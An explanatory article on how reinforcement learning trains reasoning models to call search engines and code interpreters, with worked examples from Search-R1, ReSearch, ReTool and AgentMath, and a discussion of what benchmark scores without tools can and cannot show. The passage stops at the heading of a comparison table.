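# Tool use trained into reasoning models through reinforcement learning, and what tests without tools still show

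## What it means to train a reasoning model with tools

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought in ordinary text before it answers. Since early 2025, developers have trained such models to use software tools while they reason. The model can search the web, open a page or run a short program, then use the result as it continues reasoning. Developers train it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Many standard tests of these models still run without tools, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such tests about a model that people use with tools.

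### Chains of thought, tool calls and rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use working it has already written down. Users found early on that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Willison (2024) described OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as a specialized extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI suggested that developers set aside about 25,000 tokens for the model's working, and billed them for those tokens while keeping the text hidden.

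A model can only write text, so it uses a tool, such as a web browser, by writing a tool call. The call is text in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies an input, such as a search query or a few lines of Python. The software around the model, called the harness, detects the call, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far. The model then continues writing from the text that includes the result.

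A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning, tool calls, returned results and answer. For example, one sample question in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The model might begin by writing that it needs Sweden's golds and the total, then call the search tool for the 2012 medal table. Suppose the page that comes back lists 302 golds, one of them Sweden's. The model writes that no Winter Games took place that year, so the table is complete. It then writes a line of Python, 100 * 1 / 302, gets back 0.3311, and answers "about 0.33%".

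Without tools, a model has to answer the same question by recalling the figures and doing an easy division. Another sample question from the same card asks for the average rainfall in July 2023 across California, Washington and Oregon combined. This is much harder without tools, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the figures, and a sensible average has to weight each state by its area.

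Developers have two main ways to teach a model to produce such rollouts. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example rollouts, written by people or by another model, and train the model to imitate them token by token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports that tool use is rare in natural data, so Moonshot trained the model on large numbers of synthetic rollouts and also used reinforcement learning.

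Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, but no demonstrations. The model writes its own rollouts, and each one receives a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose the model tries the Sweden question eight times and gets it right three times. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the three successful rollouts more probable and those in the other five less probable. Nobody marks which search queries were good. A useful query becomes more probable only because, over many problems, rollouts that contain it succeed more often. A rollout with a useless search and a lucky guess also receives the full reward.

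In practice the two methods are often used in sequence. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the stage that first teaches a model to call tools and interpret their output, and reinforcement learning as the stage in which the model learns by trial and error which tools to call, when and how. Tool calls add expense to the second stage that ordinary reasoning training does not have. *CacheRL* (2026) points out that every rollout can involve several calls to outside services, each of which takes seconds, may incur a fee and may have unintended side effects.

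### From prompted tools to o3

Language models used tools before they produced long chains of thought. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, learned to operate a text-based browser largely by imitating recorded human sessions. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, needed no training. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to alternate reasoning with actions. *VerlTool* (2025) classes Toolformer (2023) as a form of instruction tuning, in which a model learns patterns of tool use from automatically generated annotations.

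*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) groups most of this early work under prompting and supervised fine-tuning. It finds the same limit in the work that relies on imitation: the model reproduces fixed patterns, while reinforcement learning optimizes the result. A demonstration shows where a search was made, but not whether it was worth making or what would have happened without it.

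Reasoning with a long chain of thought developed separately from tool use. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to refine its chain of thought, catch its own mistakes and change approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

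All of this happened without tools. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) listed web browsing and file uploads among the features still missing from the early version released that day, and the model's API did not support function calling, the usual mechanism for tool calls. A test without tools therefore examined o1-preview as people used it at the time.

That changed within five months. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), published on February 2, presented a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, o1's successor. OpenAI had trained the model on tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1. According to the system card, some tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric. A second reasoning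 model graded the responses against the known answer or the rubric. The rewards were thus only partly verifiable, since a model that applies a rubric is making a judgment.

OpenAI released the general-purpose models o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025. According to *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), both were trained through reinforcement learning to use tools, which meant learning "not just how to use tools, but to reason about when to use them". For example, if a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's, the model can search for utility data, write Python to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors. It can search again if the first results are poor. The models call tools within their chain of thought (OpenAI, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, 2025). According to *Thinking with images* (OpenAI, 2025), o3 can also crop,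 zoom into and rotate a photograph as part of its reasoning. OpenAI says in the same post that the models may make redundant tool calls, so the training in when to use tools had not fully worked.

OpenAI did not describe the reward in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether o3 was rewarded for using tools in themselves or penalized for using them needlessly. It also did not disclose the mix of training tasks or the share of training that involved tools. The most serious omission for the present question is probably the lack of a comparison with a version of o3 trained for equally long without tools. OpenAI said it used about ten times more compute for this round of reinforcement learning, and without that comparison nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra training. Open projects such as Search-R1 publish their methods in full,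 but they use far smaller models.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* scheduled o3's retirement from ChatGPT for August 26, 2026, six months after o4-mini's, and the launch post now carries a notice that neither model is available there. Developers can still use both through the API, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules o4-mini's shutdown there for October 23, 2026 and o3's for December 11.

Developers still use reinforcement learning to train models to use tools. In September 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* already called tool use within reasoning a baseline feature of advanced agentic models. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats learning from rewards as one of the field's three main approaches, alongside prompting and supervised learning. Tool use has also grown in scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes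 an open model that stays stable over 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Because calls in a row are slow, Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to train a successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), to divide work among agents that run in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its model's search mode made 16.2 tool calls on average.

There is less evidence for the closed models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for its current flagship, lists web search, a code interpreter and computer use among the supported tools. The list doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model to use them, although it would be surprising if the company had dropped a method it presented as central in 2025.

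### What a test without tools can get wrong

OpenAI's announcements show how easily scores with and without tools get mixed up. In the deep research post, a table listed scores of 26.6% for deep research and 9.1% for o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. A footnote says that deep research had browsing and Python, and the other entries carry no such mark. The 17.5-point gap reflects a newer underlying model, different training and the tools, in unknown proportions. Two months later, OpenAI was more careful when it reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter. It warned readers not to compare this with the scores of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

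A fair comparison changes only the tools, so the tool gap is a model's score with tools minus its score without them on the same questions. Some developers now publish both scores. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for a 2026 model, gives them for Humanity's Last Exam and four tests of visual reasoning. What can someone with only the tool-free score infer about a model that was trained to use tools and that people use with tools on?

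Scores on tests without tools can be unrepresentative in their level, their ranking of models, and their trend over time. Invented numbers for three models illustrate the distinction.

| Model | Tool-free score | Tool-enabled score | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| New model A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| New model B | 55 | 80 | 25 |

The level is off for all three, since each scores lower without tools. This alone would do little harm. If every model gained exactly 10 points from tools, a reader could add 10 to each tool-free score, and both the ranking and the rate of progress would come out right. (Even a constant gap has to break down near the top of the scale. At 99.5% there is half a point left to gain.)

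A leads B by 5 points without tools but trails by 10 with them. The ranking reverses like this whenever the model that is behind without tools has a tool gap that exceeds the other's by more than the tool-free difference. Here B's tool gap is 15 points larger than A's, and B was only 5 points behind without tools. A buyer who chose between them on the tool-free test would pick the weaker product.

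The best tool-free score rises by 20 points from the older model to the new ones, while the best tool-enabled score rises by 35, so extrapolating from the tool-free column would considerably underestimate the rate of progress. Tool-free scores can also overstate it, because tool-enabled scores flatten as they approach 100, while tool-free scores on the same questions may keep climbing.

Errors of order and trend are harder to correct than an error of level, because no single correction fits every model. Each model's own tool gap is needed, and the sure way to find it is to run the test with tools, which makes the tool-free score unnecessary for this purpose. The gap could be estimated without that test if it followed a regular pattern, for instance if it depended on the tool-free score. The paired scores that developers have published for o3 and later models allow at least a rough check of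 whether such a pattern exists.

A model's score with tools also depends partly on how many tool calls the tester allows. OpenAI found that deep research did better on expert-level tasks the more it browsed. According to a footnote in Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company's chat site gives the model only some of the tools and fewer rounds of calls, for speed, so it may not reproduce the published benchmark scores.

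One view is that tests without tools understate what these models can do, because they take away something the model learned to rely on. Another is that such tests still capture most of the ability, since the model plans the work, judges the results and notices errors in its own reasoning, whatever tools it has. A third is that scores with tools are also misleading, because a model with a browser may find the answer online instead of working it out, and because the score depends on the search engine and the call limit as well as on the model.

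## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to search while it reasons

*Search-R1*, an academic project from March 2025 that later researchers often use as an example, shows in detail how a model can learn to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to query a copy of Wikipedia while they reasoned. The scores are now out of date, but later search agents still use the same basic loop of reasoning and searching.

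### One rollout, from question to reward

The training data consist of questions with short reference answers. The prompt contains instructions for the model to reason inside one pair of tags after every new piece of information, write a query inside a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and write the final answer inside a third. It gives no advice on what makes a good query.

One sample question asks in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. A trained 7-billion-parameter (7B) model handled it like this:

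1. The model wrote that it needed to find out about the singer, then wrote the query "Curious fragrance information" between search tags.
2. The closing tag caused the harness to pause the model, copy out the query and send it to the search engine.
3. The harness inserted the retrieved passages into the text, between another pair of tags. According to one of them, the perfume was by Britney Spears.
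4. The model resumed writing, with the passages now part of the text before it. It searched for Spears's birthplace and got back a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi.
5. It searched once more, for the location of McComb, and then wrote "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags, which ended the rollout.

During training, a program would then compare this answer with the reference and give a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for finding useful passages or for correct formatting. They also chose not to train a second neural network as a judge, because that would take more computation and because large-scale training is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

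The model may take at most four actions, counting each search and the answer. If it stops without a valid query or answer, the harness adds a statement, written as if by the model, that its action was wrong and it needs to rethink.

The third search in the example was unnecessary, since the model already had both the city and the state. Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model verifying its conclusion, but it could just as well be a wasted call. The reward is 1 with or without the extra search, so only the limit of four actions discourages extra searches during training.

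They also trained a model on the same questions without a search engine. That model reasoned that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

### From rewards to parameter updates

The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question, y is a complete rollout including the retrieved passages, and r is the reward. E is the average over many questions and rollouts. π is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities for each next token, and π₀ is a reference copy, normally the model when training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. Penalizing this divergence discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to earn rewards. Search-R1 gave the penalty a small weight, β = 0.001.

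The search engine affects the objective only through y. Training therefore doesn't require calculating how a small change in a query would change the search results, which would be impossible. As a result, it works with any search engine, or with a code interpreter instead.

A reward of 1 on its own carries little information. On an easy question most rollouts earn it, and on a hard one it may be a rare success. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, therefore compares several rollouts on the same question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, another early project on search training, write the comparison as

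Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by four, not three), so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would be about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, and the question contributes nothing to learning.

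GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. For each token, training then tries to increase

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It starts at 1. If A is positive, making the token more probable increases this expression until ρ reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain. If A is negative, the same happens in the other direction, at 1 − ε. Search-R1 used ε = 0.2, so the incentive to change a token's probability disappears once it has moved by 20%. One lucky batch of rollouts therefore can't change the model too much.

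Search-R1's main results come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO clips updates in the same way, but unlike GRPO, it trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards and uses those predictions to calculate the advantages.

### Masking the retrieved text

A successful rollout might contain 60 reasoning tokens, 10 query tokens, 200 retrieved tokens and 15 answer tokens, with an advantage of +1. If the update applied to all 285 tokens, it would also make the retrieved passages more probable, training the model to reproduce Wikipedia text. In a failed rollout, it would make the same kind of text less probable. Neither change would teach the model whether the search was a good idea, and the retrieved passages make up 70% of the tokens.

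Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. They multiply each token's term in the objective by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if the search engine supplied it, then average over only the tokens the model wrote. In the example, training acts on 85 tokens. The passages still influence training, because the model reads them before it writes the rest. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* that tool results "condition subsequent generation" but contribute no gradients. Training makes the 15 answer tokens more probable given these passages, which is how the model learns to use what it finds.

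Masking the search results raised the 7B model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1% and the 3B model's from 26.2% to 30.3%. ReSearch also masks its search results.

### What search added to training

Jin and colleagues took their training questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested the model on both sets and on five others not used in training. The search engine used E5, a model that matches queries to passages by meaning, to retrieve three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs, which is very little computing by the standards of a commercial laboratory.

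The table gives average scores over the seven sets. For each model size, it uses the better of two starting models, the base model or the version tuned to follow instructions.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no further training | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| One search with the question as query, no further training | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
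| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model over retrieval baselines. These match the differences from the second row, which are 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points.

The third row is more useful for the dispute over tests without tools. It provides the comparison for small models that is missing for o3, with the same questions and the same starting models. At 7B, the model trained by reinforcement learning without search scores roughly 9.5 points higher than the untrained model answering directly, and Search-R1 scores another 15.5 points higher. If Search-R1 had been compared only with the untrained model, all 25 points would have appeared to come from search. The 15.5 points are not a tool gap in the strict sense, because the two models were trained differently. They also come from factual questions, where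 looking things up should help more than on almost any other kind of question.

The model learned to search without any reward for searching. During the first 100 steps, the 7B base model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler. They then grew longer because it searched more often, and its rewards rose as they did. The average score was highest with three passages per query, at 43.1%, compared with 37.5% with one and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage often misses the relevant fact and that five add too much noise, which may even train the model to rely less on searches.

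### Good searches in failed rollouts

GRPO learned faster than PPO in every Search-R1 run because PPO's critic needs time to warm up, but GRPO's rewards could collapse after many steps. With the 7B base model, GRPO ended at 35.0% and PPO at 43.1%. In the other three comparisons at 3B and 7B, GRPO finished about one point ahead. One bad run out of four is weak evidence that PPO produces better models, although other groups report the same kind of collapse.

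In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the collapse partly to how GRPO assigns credit. All tokens in a failed rollout get the same negative advantage, even if the model searched well and then misread the result. They trained a 3B model and checked how often the first query in a failed rollout retrieved the same documents as the first query in a successful one. By step 140, this happened about 60% of the time, so GRPO was making these queries less probable in failed rollouts and more probable in successful ones.

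From about step 60, the probability of correct rollouts declined slowly, even as rewards kept rising. After about step 120, it fell sharply, the updates became very large, and the model began to produce nonsense. Unfamiliar text from search engines made this worse, because the model assigns lower probabilities to what it writes next, and low-probability failures have a disproportionate effect on the update.

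Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when the probability of one of the model's actions falls. This gave relative improvements over plain GRPO of 45.2% at 3B and 37.1% at 7B. Because plain GRPO collapses, these gains reflect the performance lost to the collapse more than the strength of the final model.

A more direct remedy is to find out which decisions mattered. Wang and colleagues go back to a point inside a rollout and let the model continue from there several times. The text after that point gets more credit or blame if some continuations succeed and others fail, and less if they all end the same way. With a 1.7B model and 16 rollouts per question, this method averaged 53.2 on five search benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for GRPO. It only needs a reward for the final answer.

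### Reward, starting model and search engine

ReSearch appeared in the same month as Search-R1 and independently developed nearly the same design. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Baichuan, used GRPO and gave partial credit for answers that shared some words with the reference. An answer with no overlap still received a reward of 0.1 if its format was right. They trained 7B and 32B models only on MuSiQue, a set of about 20,000 questions, and tested them on four sets of multi-step questions.

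They report an average gain of 15.81 percentage points for the 7B model over the best baseline, from about 23.1% to 39.0%. That is a relative gain of 68%, compared with 41% for Search-R1. Search-R1 was also tested on all four of these sets, and on two of them, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the best 7B scores from the two projects are less than a point apart. This agreement is reassuring, given how unstable this kind of training can be.

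In one ReSearch rollout, the model was asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where the party of the politician Martín Ramírez Pech operates. Its first search returned pages about a different Martín Ramírez. The model wrote that it had made a mistake and tried a more specific query. It then concluded that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party, looked up the Mexican election and correctly answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Chen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with this self-correction, although a single example can't show that the starting model didn't already correct itself this way. The outcome-only reward would not have penalized a mistake about the party, because any Mexican party would have led to the same answer.

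In May 2025, some of the Search-R1 team tested such design choices one at a time in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). They first added a reward for correct format, which helped base models most because they often failed to write a valid search call. The 3B base model's average rose from 30.3% to 38.9%. On Bamboogle, the original Search-R1 version had scored 8.8%, well below the 22.4% of the model trained without search. Adding the format reward raised the score to 32.3%, so the problem there seems to have been the format of the calls and not search itself. The study describes the benefit as consistent, but the format reward lowered the average in four of the twelve comparisons in its table.

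An extra reward for retrieving passages that contained the answer did not help. It lowered the average in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. This is likely because the reward for a correct final answer already encourages good searches.

More surprisingly, a general 7B model reached 43.4% after PPO training, while a 7B model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 reached only 34.4%. With GRPO, the scores were 42.0% and 10.0%. The reasoning model was worse at following the instructions for search calls, so it rarely searched early in training and had few successful searches to learn from. This is weak evidence about large reasoning models, but it shows that a model can reason well and still be bad at calling a tool.

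The quality of the search engine shaped what the model learned. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching and scored 24.1%, a little below the 27.6% of the model trained without search. With BM25, a standard keyword method, it searched more and more to make up for poor results and reached 35.2%. With E5, it made a moderate number of calls and reached 43.0%.

These models used the same search engine in training and testing. When Jin and colleagues switched engines after training, the engine used in testing mattered more than the one used in training. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model trained with E5 scored 26.5% with E5 and 60.3% with Google. A model trained with the much weaker BM25 still scored 54.0% with Google. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, switching from E5 to Google raised the E5-trained model's score only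 from 28.8% to 29.3%. GPQA is normally multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model may have been too weak for any search engine to help.

### Search agents since 2025

People now expect a search agent to do far more than take four actions on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. According to *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026), current agent systems can easily take hundreds or even thousands of steps. The text the model has to keep track of grows with every step. Even after reinforcement learning on such tasks, models still overlook evidence they have retrieved, fail to connect documents or make things up.

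Many agents now search the live web, which is awkward for training because the results change. *IterSynth* (2026) describes a compromise: the model trains on stored search results and gets live tools only when it is tested. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) connects the model to Google and Google Scholar, along with a tool that reads papers. Because the output is a research report with no single correct answer, the reward is a weighted sum:

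r = 0.7 · rubric + 0.1 · citations + 0.1 · format + 0.1 · search

The rubric lists criteria for the report. The citation part of the reward includes a check that the model retrieved the sources it cites. The search part rises with the number of tool calls, up to three, so the model gets some reward just for using its tools. Search-R1 rewarded a search only if it led to a correct answer.

Harder questions may be the most important change. If a model can answer from memory, a correct answer doesn't show whether it searched well, and if it always succeeds, GRPO provides no training signal. *SearchArt* (2026), a report from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes how to generate difficult questions in bulk. The process starts with obscure entities that a model is unlikely to know much about, chosen because they have few links in graphs built from Wikipedia. Random walks through the graph then filter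 out entities with too few connections to support a complicated question. A search agent searches the web for more about the remaining entities, adds the facts it finds to the graph and looks for gaps to fill.

The next step is to cut out small parts of this graph and rank them by difficulty. A part ranks higher if its entities have many links, it takes many steps to cross, it branches widely, and its evidence is scattered over many sources. Scattered evidence matters because even a complicated chain of facts is easy to follow if one web page contains all of it. The highest-ranked parts become questions. A baseline model attempts them without tools and then with tools, and a stronger agent produces example rollouts. Huawei used the rollouts that passed its checks for supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for both the answer and the intermediate steps.

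A model without a search engine should get almost none of these questions right, however well it reasons. The choice of questions therefore largely determines the gap between scores with and without tools, which is the comparison at the centre of this dispute.

Huawei's model has 27 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3.5. It scored 70.06% on BrowseComp, a set of short-answer questions about facts that take persistent browsing to find, and 74.39% on a Chinese counterpart. *IterSynth* lists BrowseComp scores of 49.7% for o3, 54.9% for GPT-5 and 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so Huawei's claim to match or surpass leading closed models holds against those of 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored higher at 74.9%. The testers used different harnesses, and Huawei's score reflects its base model, imitation data and harness as well as reinforcement learning.

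Models of Search-R1's generation answer very few such questions correctly. *CAFE* (2026) reports results for a Qwen2.5 7B model on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents to make results reproducible. The model got 4.4% of answers exactly right before training, 5.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% after further training with GRPO. *SearchArt* reports 63.49% for Huawei's model on the same benchmark. Better training probably explains some of the difference, but the newer model also has nearly four times as many parameters and a much stronger starting point.

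## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to run code while it reasons

A search engine can give a model facts it may not know, whereas a code interpreter only gives it a reliable way to do calculations that it could in principle do in its chain of thought. Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 that are divisible by the sum of their digits. Without tools, it has to find a clever argument or work through thousands of cases, but with an interpreter it can write a three-line loop.

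The training loop is nearly the same as for search. The program's output replaces the retrieved passages and is masked in the same way. The main difference is that a program can be wrong. If the model misspells a variable name, the interpreter returns an error message that identifies the mistake. But if it writes range(1, 10000) when it needs to include 10,000, Python stops at 9,999 and the count is one too low, with no warning.

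*ToRL* (2025), an early project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, returned error messages to the model on the hypothesis that they would help it write better code on the next try. Later projects also return error messages.

Many problems take several calls to the interpreter, so it helps if later calls can use the results of earlier ones. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to analyse images by writing Python, which ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) that keeps variables from one call to the next. In the example above, this would let the model store the matching numbers in one call and add them up in another. Each rollout has its own sandbox. If a program fails or runs for more than 15 seconds, the sandbox returns to its state after the last successful call.

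### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Models can be bad at using code in their reasoning before they are trained to do it. In *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 51.9% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, when it reasoned in text, but only 18.0% with a code interpreter. Most projects therefore start with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

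ByteDance researchers set the pattern in April 2025 with *ReTool* (Feng, Huang et al., 2025). They started with written solutions to mathematics problems and used programs and their outputs to replace the calculations that would benefit from code. They kept only the solutions that had the right format and ended in the correct answer. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these, they trained it with PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no reward for code that ran, partly to keep the model from exploiting such a reward.

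On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 26.7% before training, 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. A version trained only on text, which also had its own fine-tuning stage, reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

The model's behavior also changed, although the reward was not based on its use of code. By the end of reinforcement learning, about 98% of responses contained code, the programs were nearly five times as long, and the model called the interpreter earlier. Responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because programs had replaced long calculations.

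*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on three smaller models. In all three, reinforcement learning added far more than fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.1% at first, 13.3% after fine-tuning and 32.5% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, fell from 43.8% to 40.8% after fine-tuning, then rose to 67.5% after reinforcement learning.

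By December 2025 the same pipeline had grown much larger. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, took 346,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and had another DeepSeek model replace the heavy calculations with code. They left simple arithmetic as text so the model would not depend on code for everything. The program outputs written by the second model were only guesses, so they ran the programs and substituted the real outputs. This produced 302,000 usable rollouts, to which they added 14,000 in which the model diagnoses and repairs a program that failed.

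An 8B model fine-tuned on 20,000 uncleaned rollouts scored 35.3% on the 2024 AIME. Correcting the format alone raised the score to 47.4%, and the remaining cleaning steps raised it to 60.5%.

Luo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on 42,000 problems, leaving out any that their fine-tuned 8B model had solved in all eight attempts. With the full set of examples, this stage raised the 8B model's score from 78.4% to 89.8% and its average number of calls per problem from 27 to 31.

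The larger versions had a smaller advantage, or none, over models that reason only in text. The 30B version scored 90.6%, compared with 87.7% for Alibaba's text-only reasoning model of the same size. The 235B version, which had fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, scored 93.4%, slightly below the 94.2% of its text-only counterpart.

### Unfamiliar text and unstable training

Interpreter output, like unfamiliar search results, can destabilize training even when it is masked. Xue and colleagues found that after such output, the model becomes more erratic and picks tokens that it gave very low probabilities. Those tokens become part of the next turn's input, which makes the problem worse. In one rollout, the model wrote normally in the first turn but produced nonsense by the fourth.

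Xue and colleagues also show why such tokens have a disproportionate effect on training. The size of a token's update is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

where ρ and A are the probability ratio and advantage from the training objective, P(c) is the probability of the token that the model chose, and the sum runs over every token it could have chosen. Suppose the model has two options, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If it picks the likely one, the square root is about 0.014. If it picks the unlikely one, it is about 1.4, a hundred times larger.

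The ratio ρ can make this worse. In a failed rollout, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability down by more than 20%, but it sets no limit on ρ if the probability rises. If other updates raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, ρ is 100.

To fix this, they exclude any rollout with a void turn from the update. In a void turn, the model writes neither a complete program nor a final answer, usually because it has broken off early or started repeating itself. Filtering directly by token probability or by ρ did not stabilize training.

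Without the filter, training a 7B model with code gave worse results than training it with text alone. With the filter, the model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 22.1% for text-only training. A failed attempt at training with tools may therefore show only that the training was unstable.

### Very long rollouts

In AgentMath, difficult problems took an average of about 24,000 tokens and 27 tool calls during training, and some took far more. If the training system waits for every rollout in a batch to finish, a few slow ones leave most of the hardware idle.

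Luo and colleagues therefore split rollouts into segments of at most 24,000 tokens and 24 calls. When a rollout reaches either limit, the system pauses it, works on other problems, and resumes it in a later round. This made training 2.2 to 2.5 times faster. Combined with other changes, such as letting the model work on one rollout while another waits for its program to finish, splitting made training four to five times faster.

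They also raised the overall limits in stages, from 48,000 tokens and 48 calls to 96,000 tokens and 96 calls, whenever more than 10% of rollouts were cut off. One drawback of splitting rollouts is that the model changes between segments, so it is trained partly on choices it might no longer make.

### Which step earned the reward

As with search, a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones when a model uses code. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate model to judge whole rollouts. Its training data pairs poor rollouts with repaired versions.

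It is difficult to decide what a good rollout looks like. One way to select examples is to mark down those that contain words of doubt such as "maybe" or "recheck". But Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that the strongest of their three models used "check" and "wait" more often than the weaker ones, so this criterion may remove some useful habits.

Comparing alternatives from the same point avoids such a judgement. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, start with two ordinary rollouts. They pick a point where the model was unsure what to write next and insert a short hint that ends with the opening of a code block, which forces the model to write a program. The model then completes the solution twice from there. Repeating this at two more points gives a tree with eight complete rollouts.

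Each part of the tree gets a value r, the share of the rollouts passing through it that end in a correct answer. Its advantage is

A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)]

Here s is the part being scored, the root stands for the whole tree, and the parent is the text just before s. Suppose half of all rollouts in the tree succeed. At one fork, the original text continuation fails and both continuations with code succeed, so the text before the fork has a value of 2/3. Each code continuation then has an advantage of about +0.83 and the text continuation about −1.17, so the decision to use code at that point gets the credit.

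Li and colleagues used this to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Forcing the model to try code mattered because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries. When they used ToRL's method, which only prompts the model to use tools and rewards correct answers, the trained model made no tool calls, though it still scored 71.3% on the 2024 AIME.

Fine-tuning on ReTool's examples did worse, cutting the score from 52.2% to 17.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 23.3%. The examples contain much shorter reasoning than the model normally produces, so the model probably learned to produce shorter reasoning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had much better results with Qwen3-8B, so the damage depends on the model and the training details.

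### How much code adds

Four of these projects allow a comparison between reinforcement learning with code and with text alone. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME.

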